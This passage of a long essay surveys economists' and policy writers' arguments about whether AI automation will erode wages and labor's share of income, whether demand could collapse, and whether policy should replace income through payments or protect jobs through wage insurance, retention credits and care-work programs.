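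Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reaches a similar conclusion but relies less on economics. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people will overwhelmingly prefer human partners to robots, so courtship and the competition for status around it will survive, and a flawless mass-produced gift will not impress a date. He also says Trammell and Patel take a one-sided view of human nature. He argues that if people in a world of abundance will still be jealous of those who own more, they will presumably still want one another's company and attention, and will pay for it.

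Thompson's favorite example is podcasting, a job that didn't exist thirty years ago. But one podcaster can entertain millions, so podcasting may support a few stars and not many others. He assumes that demand for humans will be spread widely enough to employ most people, but his examples don't show this.

### Trammell's reply

Trammell takes the relational argument seriously enough to show how it could work. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people whose satisfaction u comes from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

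u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live very well without human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices depend on how much the last one adds, so machine-made goods become almost worthless when they are plentiful. If human services stay fixed at one unit, labor gets 9 percent of all spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent when there are five and 99 percent when there are ten.

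Trammell still expects labor's share to fall toward zero in the long run, mainly because machines will also produce new kinds of goods. If the ten units of machine-made goods were ten different products, each as appealing as the first, labor's share of spending would be 1 percent instead of 99.

He illustrates this with Mongolia in the year 1000. Economists there could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers get almost none of our spending, because people invented cars and smartphones, and most of us would rather have a first car than twice as many horses. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now, though nobody else can make it. It lost share to hundreds of new drinks rather than to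 a single rival.

Trammell has several other reasons for doubt.

- **Time.** A human performance takes up an evening that people could spend on something better. Some passengers already prefer a self-driving taxi to one with a driver, and they might turn down the driver even if the ride were free.
- **Other scarce things.** Natural beaches and historical artifacts are also in limited supply, so they could absorb the money that Imas expects people to spend on one another.
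- **Status.** The rich can compete by owning rockets and newspapers, or simply by being richer, and none of this has to involve buying human services. Those who compete by accumulating wealth will end up with more of it.

Imas answers that most relational work is in ordinary jobs like teaching and medicine, so singers and ballerinas are the wrong examples. He argues that removing the routine tasks from these jobs would make the human part more central to what people pay for. He also thinks today's rich are a useful guide to future spending, since they can already buy almost any machine-made product and still spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal service.

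In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replies that the rich have probably bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer without spending a noticeable share of its income on performers. The economist Joachim Hubmer found a similar pattern in recent US history. Richer households do favor labor-intensive products, but labor's share of income fell anyway because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

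I think Trammell has the stronger argument about the very long run, because we can't infer from what rich people buy today what people will want once machines have invented many more things. But Imas argues only that labor's share will remain substantial, and he accepts that it may shrink. To settle that, someone would have to measure how much more people would pay for a human teacher or nurse if a machine did the job equally well, and Imas says nobody has collected such data.

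Even if Imas is right, many relational workers would depend on the spending of a small wealthy group if owners receive most of the income. That would preserve jobs but do little to reduce inequality.

### What a falling labor share does to wages

Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from an economy where machines can replace people more easily to one where labor's share of income is zero. He describes a long period in between, when capital's share might be 50, 60 or even 70 percent. People would still earn wages then, and governments could still help them with training or wage subsidies.

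Comparative advantage can keep people employed even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or serve 50 tables in a day, and a person can write one report or serve ten tables. For each table it serves, the robot gives up two reports, while the person gives up a tenth of a report, so it makes sense for the robot to write and the person to serve. But the restaurant could get those ten tables served with a fifth of a robot's day. If robots rent for $20 a day, the person can earn at most $4 a day, unless diners will pay more for a human waiter.

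In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks economists rely too much on comparative advantage, because it guarantees that there is something useful for a person to do, but not that the pay will cover food. Patel adds that firms designed around very fast machines may not find it worthwhile to fit a slow human into the process. Trammell is less gloomy about wages than about labor's share. He points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth, and that humans could likewise gain from trading with the owners of robots. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero if machine-made alternatives become so good that human services aren't worth anyone's time.

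Albrecht's model assumes that the number of workers is fixed, that savers always require the same return and that giving up a dollar of consumption always buys the same amount of capital. Trammell disputes the last assumption, because robots that build robots could make capital much cheaper relative to what people consume. Cheaper capital could also help labor, since Trammell's example of labor earning 99 percent of spending requires machines to become extremely cheap. Albrecht says he doesn't know how most of these things will turn out.

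Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, accept that labor's share of income may fall but argue that output would probably grow enough to raise wages anyway. They prove that the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker, and they estimate that labor's share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they study. For the United States, they find that each 1 percent fall in the share raises wages by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

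The proof assumes constant returns to scale (doubling both capital and labor doubles output) and competition. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if labor's share falls because powerful companies keep more of the money, wages fall too.

I would not put much weight on the 2.4 percent figure. The calculation holds general efficiency constant while labor's share changes, but what counts as constant efficiency depends on the units used to measure capital. If you enter capital in thousands of dollars per hour worked instead of dollars, and keep the formula's other numbers the same, a lower labor share reduces American wages instead of raising them. Wages can clearly rise while labor's share falls, but these estimates are poor evidence that they will.

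Autor and Kausik don't think higher average wages would remove the political danger, because some workers could still lose. They also fear that democratic governments could become unstable if most people own little capital.

### Would anyone be left to buy things?

Another pessimistic argument is that automation will wreck the economy for owners too, because workers without wages can't buy what the machines produce. In February 2026, James van Geelen of the investment research firm Citrini and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reported that it spread quickly among investors. According to Capital Brief, share prices in the memo have fallen 38 percent and unemployment has reached 10 percent. Brady (2026) explains the memo's term "Ghost GDP" as the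 output of an economy in which AI greatly increases profits but severely reduces demand.

The memo describes a chain reaction in which professionals lose their jobs and take gig work, which pushes down pay for everyone already doing it. Then, as Fortune (2026) summarizes it, borrowers with excellent credit can no longer afford their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans because customers use AI to write their own software.

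In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out the conditions for output to fall in this way. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where machines learn to catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts. The workers have no income. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items even though its machines could produce 10,000.

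In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. If labor gets 60 percent of income, people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. With another 38 units of spending that doesn't depend on income, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. If labor's share drops to 5 percent, the average falls to 23.5 cents. Even if lower prices raise the fixed spending to 40, output is only 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

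The story is coherent, but this calculation assumes that whatever the owners save disappears. Normally other people borrow savings and invest them. In Imas's example, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to make up for the lost consumption. Output falls only if owners want nothing more for themselves, can't find anything worth investing in even at very low interest rates, and governments don't step in. Imas sent his essay to Trammell, who objected that these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point.

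The investment condition looks especially odd in an AI boom, because if AI can replace most workers, somebody will surely want to build more data centers and robots. Albrecht notes in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and that the Citrini scenario requires this investment to boom while the customers who would justify it disappear. He adds that falling prices would slow the downward spiral. Citadel Securities lists similar conditions, including near-total replacement of labor and no government response, in a reply quoted by Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026).

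Imas also discusses a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks more slowly. Young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's equipment. If software lowers wages, they save less and the stock of equipment shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then ends up 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people are instead permanently better off.

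These are good reasons to doubt that demand would collapse permanently. They are weaker reasons to doubt a recession, and Imas himself finds it plausible that rapid automation could put many people out of work for a while. Total spending also doesn't show who is spending. GDP could grow quickly because owners were buying robots from one another, even while most people got poorer.

### The messy middle

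The policy researcher Molly Kinder describes a less dramatic outcome, which she calls the messy middle. In it, people lose good jobs and find worse-paid ones, and output grows too little to make up for their losses. There is no crash and perhaps little unemployment.

Automatic switching took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace the telephone operators who connected calls by hand, even though the technology already existed. Imas, summarizing a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, says that the operators found other work but earned less, and that most were underemployed.

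Imas thinks a slow "drip" of this kind might be among the worst outcomes politically. If unemployment jumps by two or three percentage points in a short time, politicians treat it as an emergency, and the pandemic showed how fast they can send out money. But a former operator who now has a worse job isn't counted as unemployed.

Trammell considers the messy middle possible but unlikely to last, because AI would have to be good enough to replace people but hardly cheaper than they are. Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 loses her job to AI and finds a new one that pays $80,000. If the AI costs $190,000, her old employer saves $10,000, which would cover a twelfth of the $120,000 she lost. If the AI costs $20,000, the saving would cover all of it, with $60,000 left over. Patel adds that an AI able to replace all software engineers could probably do many other office jobs, so the total savings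 would be huge.

I'm not sure the window is as narrow as they think. In the Anthropic Institute's model of a "so-so" technology, output grew by 7 percent, but compensating office workers and professionals would have used up most of the gains. Even if there is enough money, it may not reach the right people. Patel himself points out that the government doesn't know who lost a job because of AI, and that voters on ordinary wages might not agree to send $200,000 a year to a laid-off engineer.

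Trammell's other reason for optimism is that such productive machines would bring high returns on savings and rapidly falling prices, so even small savings would soon buy a lot. That would help many households, but the quarter of Americans with no net wealth would have nothing to invest.

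## The case that income and respect should not depend on jobs

Economists who disagree about whether wages will survive mostly agree that losing them would be a disaster. Another tradition holds that it would be a disaster only because societies distribute income and respect through jobs, and that the end of paid work could be good if people got both in some other way.

### Keynes and Russell on leisure

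The best-known statement of this view is Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a world depression, he predicted that living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He expected "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, to be temporary. After that, people could share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

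Keynes looked forward to an age of leisure with some dread, because people had spent so long learning to strive. He thought the idle rich were already living in that future, and that most of those with no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at it. But he expected morals to change, so that people would see the love of money as a kind of illness and honor those who knew how to enjoy life.

The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls Keynes's prediction of leisure far off the mark. Keynes had admitted that the desire to feel superior to other people might be insatiable, which left room for his prediction to be wrong. Imas's forecast of plentiful human jobs relies on much the same desire.

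The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), was more suspicious of the work ethic itself. He argued that warriors, priests and landowners had always lived off other people's labor, and that it was easier to persuade those people that work was a duty than to force them. He imagined a factory that makes all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day. Someone invents a machine that doubles each worker's output. Everyone could now work four hours, but instead half the workers lose their jobs and the other half work as long as before.

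Russell ignores the jobs created when buyers spend what they save on pins. Imas thinks Ricardo overlooked the same thing. Russell's example still shows that society can use a machine to gain free time instead of extra goods, and that nobody asked the pin makers which they wanted.

His evidence that people could already work much less is weaker. During the First World War, millions of people left ordinary production for the army and the munitions factories, yet he says unskilled workers on the Allied side lived better than before or since. He rejects borrowing as an explanation because nobody can eat a loaf that doesn't exist yet. But a country can import bread on credit and put off repairing its railways, so wartime living standards may have been higher than the remaining workers could sustain.

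### Who should stop working first

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) quote the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that the goal of the future is full unemployment. They work out when that goal would be sensible.

In this argument, labor is economically redundant when the machines that replace a worker cost less than keeping the worker alive. This could happen fairly quickly. If replacing someone costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every two years, it will reach $1,000 in about 40 years. Wages could fall below subsistence even if production still needed a few people, such as someone to switch on the machines every morning, because everybody else would compete for those jobs. People would then have to live on capital or public payments, and the median American family's wealth equals only about two years of income.

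Korinek and Juelfs then ask how much anyone should work. In their basic model, a person's well-being is

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ), where c = wℓ + T

Here c is consumption, c₀ is the minimum needed to survive, ℓ is the fraction of available time spent working, w is what the person would produce by working all the available time, and T is income from other sources. The functions u and v give the value of consumption and leisure, and each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. As T rises, the extra money from working matters less, and at some point it no longer makes up for the lost free time.

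Suppose survival costs $10,000 a year, someone could produce at most $60,000 a year, and u and v are both logarithms. She works half the available time if she has $10,000 from other sources, a quarter of it if she has $40,000, and not at all if she has $70,000.

A planner who wanted to maximize total well-being, counting everyone equally, would give everyone the same income but assign more work to the most productive people. Say a surgeon produces $100 of value an hour, a clerk produces $10, and together they need $800 a day. The surgeon can produce that alone in eight hours. If they split the hours equally, the clerk works more than seven hours to save the surgeon about 45 minutes. As machines produce more, the planner therefore lets the least productive people stop working first. Many welfare systems do the opposite and make people with low earning power work for their benefits.

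No real government could carry out this plan, since the surgeon would have little reason to keep working. Korinek and Juelfs present it as an ideal for judging actual policies.

### When the state should encourage work

Jobs also provide structure, purpose and company. Korinek and Juelfs add these to the model and find that some people should go on working even if they produce nothing, because they value work so much. Others would gladly give up their jobs in exchange for a payment smaller than their wage. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that this second group includes the nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide who, according to Gallup, are not engaged at work. That seems too broad, because someone who is bored at work may still miss the routine and the colleagues.

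An unconditional income lets people decide for themselves how much to work. The state has a reason to push them toward work only if their work benefits others in ways that wages don't reflect, or if they underestimate how much it benefits them. In the model, the right subsidy is the unreflected benefit to others plus the amount by which people underestimate the benefit to themselves. If an hour of someone's work is worth $2 to colleagues who enjoy her company, and $3 more to herself than she realizes, the subsidy is $5. If she is a workaholic who overestimates the benefit to herself by $6, the total is negative, and the state should tax her work by $4 an hour.

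Korinek and Juelfs list political stability among the ways one person's work benefits others. If mass idleness led to riots, that alone could justify paying people to work. But they doubt that citizens would agree on what the benefits are, and conjecture that in the long run there will be better ways to provide them.

Korinek and Juelfs offer little evidence for that conjecture beyond the contrast between unemployment and retirement. Both take away a job, but people dread unemployment, while retirement makes them happier on average. They conclude that customs and public attitudes account for much of the harm of unemployment. They accept that attitudes may take a generation to change, and would let governments in the meantime support jobs for people who want them.

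### How closely people connect work and meaning

The economist Daniel Susskind (2023) finds in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that the connection between work and meaning varies enormously. In a survey of adults in 17 rich countries, 25 percent mentioned their occupation when asked what made their lives meaningful. About half of American workers say they get a sense of identity from their job.

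Views of work have also varied over time. Ancient Thebes barred people from public office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years, and Aristotle thought citizens should not live as artisans or tradesmen. Marx believed that factory work cut people off from their true selves but that the right kind of work would let them flourish.

The survey figures may understate how much work matters to people, because those asked an open question may not mention something they take for granted. Unemployment also usually lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains. Susskind replies that such findings come from societies built around work. They show that a job can give life meaning, but not that nothing else could. By the same reasoning, they don't show that people would cope well without jobs.

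Susskind treats providing income and providing meaning as separate problems. A basic income directly addresses only the first. A job guarantee, under which the state employs anyone who can't find work, tries to address both. He argues that a government choosing between them can't stay neutral about what makes a good life, because each policy rests on a view about whether people need jobs to live well.

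### How many jobs are pointless?

If many existing jobs were useless, societies could cut back on work right away. The anthropologist David Graeber made this argument in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book. He defined a "bullshit job" as one so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it can't justify it, yet has to pretend it is justified. His examples included corporate lawyers, lobbyists and marketing staff, whom he compared to a feudal lord's retinue. He contrasted them with cleaners and refuse collectors, whose jobs were badly paid but obviously useful.

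Graeber concluded that society could do without at least half of all work, relying heavily on a YouGov poll and on stories from people who had written to him. Writers who want a much shorter working week, such as David Frayne, have drawn on his estimates. Susskind repeats a British figure of almost 40 percent that appears to come from the same poll.

*Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) checked the theory against large surveys of EU employees. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used a survey covering 37 countries, and *'Bullshit' After All?* (Walo, 2023) used a survey of 1,811 American workers. All the figures below are from 2015.

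| Survey | What workers said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, UK | Their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Walo, US | They never or rarely feel useful to society | 19% |
| Dur and van Lent, UK | Their job is not useful to society | 10% |
| Dur and van Lent, 37 countries | Their job is not useful to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, UK and Ireland | They rarely or never feel they are doing useful work | 5.6% |
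| Soffia and colleagues, EU | They rarely or never feel they are doing useful work | 4.8% |

The wording matters a great deal, since British workers gave very different answers to differently worded questions in the same year. A plumber can be sure that she is useful to her customers without believing that she contributes to "the world". Another 17 percent of workers in the 37 countries neither agreed nor disagreed that their job was useful, so the lowest figures may understate how many workers have doubts.

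Graeber also thought that pointless jobs were becoming more common. But the European share fell after 2005, when it was about 7 percent, and Dur and van Lent find no clear trend since 1989.

The evidence on occupations is more mixed. In Europe, 9.7 percent of refuse collectors and similar workers felt useless, compared with 1.3 percent of legal professionals, the reverse of what Graeber predicted. Soffia and colleagues think bad management and a lack of respect explain more than the job itself. But Walo compared Americans whose work was equally routine, independent and well managed. Those in finance and sales were still more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*.

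These numbers are much too small to support the claim that half of all work could disappear without anyone noticing. They also create a problem for the wider post-work argument, because most workers think they are doing something useful and would lose that sense of being useful along with the job.

Graeber's claim that useless work harms the people who do it has better support. British workers who felt their work was useless scored 49 on a 100-point scale of well-being, compared with 65 for the rest, although unhappy people may also be more likely to call their work useless. If useless work is part of the cause, a government that created pointless jobs to protect people's dignity might well fail.

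### Does respect depend on contribution?

Daron Acemoglu doubts that people could find purpose in redistributed income, however generous. The philosopher John Rawls wrote that a lack of meaningful work destroys citizens' self-respect, and he saw a role for the state as employer of last resort. Many people share the underlying intuition that respect goes to those who contribute and that no law can change this. In Dur and van Lent's survey, 77 percent of workers said it was important to have a job useful to society.

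One answer is that people can contribute a great deal without having a job, as unpaid carers and volunteers do. Societies have also changed which contributions they honor, as the law in Thebes shows.

Retired people are respected even though they no longer work, largely because others believe they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old who has never worked can't claim to have earned it. Korinek and Juelfs propose telling a similar story, that humanity as a whole has completed its economic mission and can now retire. It is hard to know whether individuals would take much pride in that.

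Heirs come closest to having social standing without contributing anything. Russell observed that Europeans respected idle landowners more than they respected workers. But part of an heir's standing comes from being richer than other people, and a payment that everyone receives can't make the recipients richer than each other.

None of these groups is evidence that people will respect someone who has no job, has never contributed and is no richer than the neighbors. This matters a lot if machines in an automated economy are also better at things like raising children and looking after the old, and nobody minds having machines do them, but less if people can still be useful to one another in such ways.

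### Would workers resent people who don't work?

Russell thought it unjust for anyone to consume more than they produce, as long as labor is unpleasant. He defended a four-hour working day, not complete idleness at other people's expense. Korinek and Juelfs's ideal plan seems likely to cause resentment, because a surgeon would work all day for the same income as a clerk who stays at home.

A real basic income would be less provocative. The surgeon would receive it too and would keep her wage after tax, so she would always have more money than if she didn't work. Korinek and Juelfs also expect unconditional payments to raise wages and improve working conditions, because employers would compete harder for the people who still wanted jobs. These gains would last only while employers needed those people. Workers might also pay much of the cost of the basic income unless governments taxed land,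 capital or other assets that gain value from automation.

Keynes and Russell would avoid the conflict by sharing the remaining work, so that nobody was completely idle. The example of the surgeon and the clerk shows the drawback of sharing. The drawback is greater when the work needs long training, because a society whose surgeons work half-time has to train twice as many.

Resentment also depends on whom people consider entitled to an income. Russell guessed that 99 percent of British wage earners would be shocked by a proposal to pay the King no more than a working man. People who accept a rich king but despise an unemployed neighbor don't object to all unearned income, so their attitudes could change. But parents have taught their children for generations that hard work is a virtue, and jobs could disappear faster than that belief. Full automation would eventually leave few workers to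 feel resentful. The conflict would probably be worst well before then, when millions of people still had to work while millions of others no longer did.

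## The case for protecting work itself

One way to avoid that conflict is to keep a job available for everyone who wants one. Supporters see contributing through work as part of a person's dignity, so they think replacing every lost wage would still leave much of the harm of losing work. The main recent version of this view is Gene Sperling's economic dignity compact, which calls for a "people with purpose preference" in national policy. Government would favor uses of AI that assist workers over uses that replace them, and it would pay for new jobs where old ones disappeared anyway.

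### Why contribution might matter

Sperling's definition of economic dignity includes the capacity to care for a family, the chance to pursue one's potential, and the right to work free from domination and humiliation, so having a job isn't enough. He cites accounts of meat-processing workers who wore diapers because the line moved too fast for bathroom breaks.

The Catholic Church has taught something similar for over a century. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II distinguished the objective side of work (the tools and what people make with them) from the subjective side (the person who does the work). He held that work's value comes mainly from the person, who develops by working. He therefore gave labor priority over capital, which he considered only a collection of things. He called unemployment benefits a duty but regarded unemployment as an evil, and he warned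 that technology could turn from an ally into almost an enemy when it took people's jobs.

The current pope, Leo XIV, has applied this teaching to AI. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. In November he told employers and trade unionists in Buenos Aires that access to work for all must remain a priority of public policy, according to Lejtman's *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (2026). He added that depriving people of work wounds their dignity, according to Gestión's *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026). He also wants governments to judge an economic model partly by whether people can find work, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Unregulated AI Threatening Jobs and Workers' Dignity* (2026).

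The philosopher Michael Sandel reaches a similar conclusion without theology. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), he argues that governments have come to treat citizens mostly as consumers, pursuing cheap goods and growth and at best compensating those who lose out. But people also want to be valued as producers of things their fellow citizens need. A laid-off machinist with a generous basic income might be able to buy as much as before but no longer supply anything that others want.

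John Paul II and Sandel both want to keep people in work, but for different reasons. John Paul II holds that work has value because a person does it, while Sandel holds that workers earn esteem because others need what they provide. This difference becomes important once machines can do the same job.

### The argument against universal payments

Sperling opposes both UBI and universal basic capital, which would give each person income-producing assets, for three reasons. First, he argues, neither policy accounts for the meaning and company that people find in work, or for the huge amount of useful work that nobody currently pays for. Second, both rest on a mistaken idea of what "universal" should mean. Universal health care guarantees treatment to anyone who falls ill, rather than sending the same check to the sick and the healthy. Third, equal payments do little for the people whom a disruption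 hits hardest, since an engineer who lost her job would get the same payment as a colleague who kept hers.

He compares the cost of a basic income with the cost of creating jobs. Andrew Yang's proposed basic income, the Freedom Dividend, would cost over $3 trillion a year. For half of that, the government could pay for 20 million jobs at $75,000 each. The $3 trillion figure overstates the net cost, since many households would return part of the payment in taxes, but the new workers would also pay taxes, and they would produce something.

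These arguments are most convincing when money is short. If AI made the economy grow as fast as it does in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, a government might be able to afford a basic income as well as the jobs. The claim about meaning would then be the only argument left against universal payments, and it would apply only if the payments led people or governments to give up on work.

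### How governments could keep people in work

Governments could try to change which technologies companies build. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), argue that new technology has not automatically benefited workers, and that the outcome depends on how people use it and who controls it. They want developers to aim for "machine usefulness". For example, a program could help a junior electrician diagnose a rare fault, making her more valuable, rather than imitate what she already does and make her easier to replace. *On AI and Jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes Acemoglu's proposals for steering AI in this direction, which include taxes that favor employment, more say for workers inside companies, and a federal agency to fund technology that complements people. He thinks such technology needs subsidies because automation is easier to make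 money from. He would accept a temporary slowdown in AI progress to achieve this.

But the same software can help one worker and replace another. Sperling praises IBM for building a tool that handles 94 percent of routine human resources tasks and spending the savings on more engineers and sales staff, though human resources clerks might object. IKEA is a better example because it retrained many call center workers as interior design advisers after AI took over their duties. A funding agency would have to guess whether a new tool would help workers or replace them. States are also trying more direct controls. Brookings describes emerging policies that range from keeping a human in the loop when companies automate to a "right to retraining".

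Lower taxes on employment would make workers cheaper relative to machines. Sperling cites research by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the United States effectively taxes labor at 26 percent and software and equipment at roughly 5 percent. Suppose, as a simplification, that these rates are surcharges, and that a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. The employer would pay $126 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine, and so would buy the machine even though it uses more resources. With a 15 percent tax on both, the worker would cost $115 and the machine $126.50, so the employer would keep the worker. At the current rates, a machine can cost up to 20 percent more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax.

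Equal taxes would therefore stop the "so-so" automation that displaces people and saves very little money, but they couldn't protect a job that a machine does for a tenth of the wage. Sperling also wants a minimum wage well above $15 an hour, which would give employers more reason to automate. He concedes that this could eliminate some jobs and expects publicly funded jobs to make up for the loss. Wage subsidies, which he also supports, would raise low pay without making workers more expensive to hire.

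Retention incentives pay employers to keep workers. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can preserve employment during a shock but can also prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. They can also be expensive, because the government pays for jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a company with 1,000 workers would keep 900 of them without a credit and 950 with one. At $10,000 per retained worker, the government spends $9.5 million to save 50 jobs, or $190,000 per job. Requiring a new role should reduce this waste, unless employers just change people's job titles.

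Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If someone's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the scheme covers half the difference, she gets $7,500 a year for a limited time. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a version that pays the whole difference. Because wage insurance starts when a person finds work, which is when unemployment benefits stop, it gives people a reason to accept a new job quickly and begin learning a new career. Anthropic cites American evidence that it shortens time out of work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

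Sperling would offer wage insurance to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. An earlier American program supported only workers who could prove they had lost their jobs because of trade, and the investigations often delayed help until it was too late to do much good. Proving that AI caused a job loss would probably be harder. But wage insurance only works if people can find new jobs, so it suits Molly Kinder's "messy middle" much better than an economy where employers have stopped hiring.

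If AI reduces the demand for labor, a shorter working week could spread the remaining work among more people. An employer who needs 4,000 hours of work a week can hire 100 people for 40 hours or 125 people for 32. In the United States, hiring 125 means buying health insurance for 25 more workers, so Sperling thinks the government would have to separate insurance from employment or subsidize the extra cost.

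A public job guarantee, which the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl tried from 2020, goes furthest. It offers everyone a job at a fixed wage, so private employers have to roughly match that pay to keep their staff. The program grows when those employers lay people off and shrinks when they hire. Sperling's narrower plan would fund particular kinds of jobs, some through states and cities, without promising to hire everybody.

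### What Anthropic and Amodei endorsed

Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essay, both published in June 2026, overlap with Sperling on several points but stop well short of a job guarantee.

| Instrument | Anthropic | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Steering technology | Would support rules and incentives that slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent and the economy couldn't adapt | Wants policy to slow job loss |
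| Lower taxes on employment | Not proposed | Not proposed |
| Retention incentives | Yes | Yes |
| Wage insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Job guarantee | Not proposed, but sees a case for much more public spending on care and community work if unemployment passes historical peaks | Not proposed |

Amodei says governments should readily accept the costs and inefficiencies of pro-employment policies, because AI-driven growth will probably make up for them. He thinks finding meaning matters more than income in the end, but that policy can't provide meaning directly and can only give society time to work out how to find it. Sperling is more ambitious, since he believes government can create meaningful jobs on a large scale.

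Anthropic also argues against protecting work for too long. If demand for human labor fell permanently, measures such as retention credits could make things worse by strengthening the link between jobs and income just when society needed to loosen it. In that case, the company expects to phase some of them out. Anthropic sells the technology that automates work, so it has an interest in keeping its customers free to automate. But it supports regulating the pace of displacement, as long as the rules bind every firm.

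### A job that a machine could do better

Suppose a town employs twenty clerks to process building permits. Everyone knows that software would be faster and make fewer mistakes, but the town keeps the clerks because it believes in the dignity of work. Would the clerks' neighbors respect them for doing the job?

Amodei points out that people still revere chess players, Go players and mountain climbers, although machines can do all these things better. But people who watch chess want to see what a person can do, which doesn't matter to someone who just wants a permit. Chess fans also mostly admire the best players, so this kind of admiration couldn't support the standing of millions of average workers.

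On Sandel's account, the clerks would struggle to earn respect through their work. He quotes Martin Luther King Jr., who told striking sanitation workers in Memphis in 1968 that they were as important as doctors, because diseases would spread if they stopped collecting garbage. That is a powerful reason to respect a sanitation worker, but it no longer applies once a robot truck is available to do the job. The clerks' neighbors might even resent them for making everyone wait.

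Catholic teaching is more favorable to the clerks. In Argentina, Leo XIV said that an algorithm can't replace the intrinsic value of a worker's presence and effort, according to La Nación's *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026). If effort has value in itself, the software doesn't make the clerks' effort less valuable. But this is a claim about what the clerks deserve, and their neighbors may not accept it. It also applies equally to the effort of tending a garden or caring for a sick parent, so it doesn't explain why the effort has to be paid.

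Many people seem to care about effort for its own sake. Sperling cites a finding that, in a world where machines do almost all paid work, Americans would prefer by two to one that aid depend on some effort or contribution. But this finding is about the conditions for aid, and some respondents may have wanted effort in return for aid without admiring effort itself. *On AI and Jobs* adds that even in feudal and caste societies, people in every rank had a role that could make them feel useful, whereas the clerks would know that nobody depended on their role.

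A protected job probably confers much more respect when people want a human to do it than when they only want the result. Respect may also depend on how visible the protection is. A clerk whose employer quietly receives a tax credit looks like any other employee, unlike a clerk in a public program for people with no other prospects. Hidden subsidies might preserve respect, but only until people find out how little the job is needed.

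### Make-work and missing care workers

Critics call such jobs make-work. Paying a former clerk $40,000 to do a pointless job, plus $10,000 for supervision and office space, costs taxpayers a quarter more than simply giving her the $40,000, and she loses about 2,000 hours a year. That could be worthwhile only if the job did her a lot of good, but people who consider their work useless tend to have low well-being. Having to look busy all day may well be more humiliating than being openly unemployed.

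Sperling replies that there is no need to invent pointless work. He notes that President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal programs of the 1930s put people to work in national parks and brought library books to remote rural areas, rather than simply paying people to dig ditches. Today he sees a shortage of millions of "double dignity" jobs, which would give the worker a decent living while helping someone else live with dignity. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, but there are only about 1.5 million skilled support workers, about 40 percent of whom leave within a year, often for better-paid service jobs. Eight million students attend schools with no counselor.

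This answers the charge of make-work well, because a disabled person who needs help dressing benefits from it whatever anyone thinks about the dignity of labor. Anthropic makes the same point about its own proposal for public investment in such work, which would fill real staffing gaps even if people disagree about the value of having a job. The shortage also seems to come more from low pay than from a lack of willing people, since so many carers leave for better wages.

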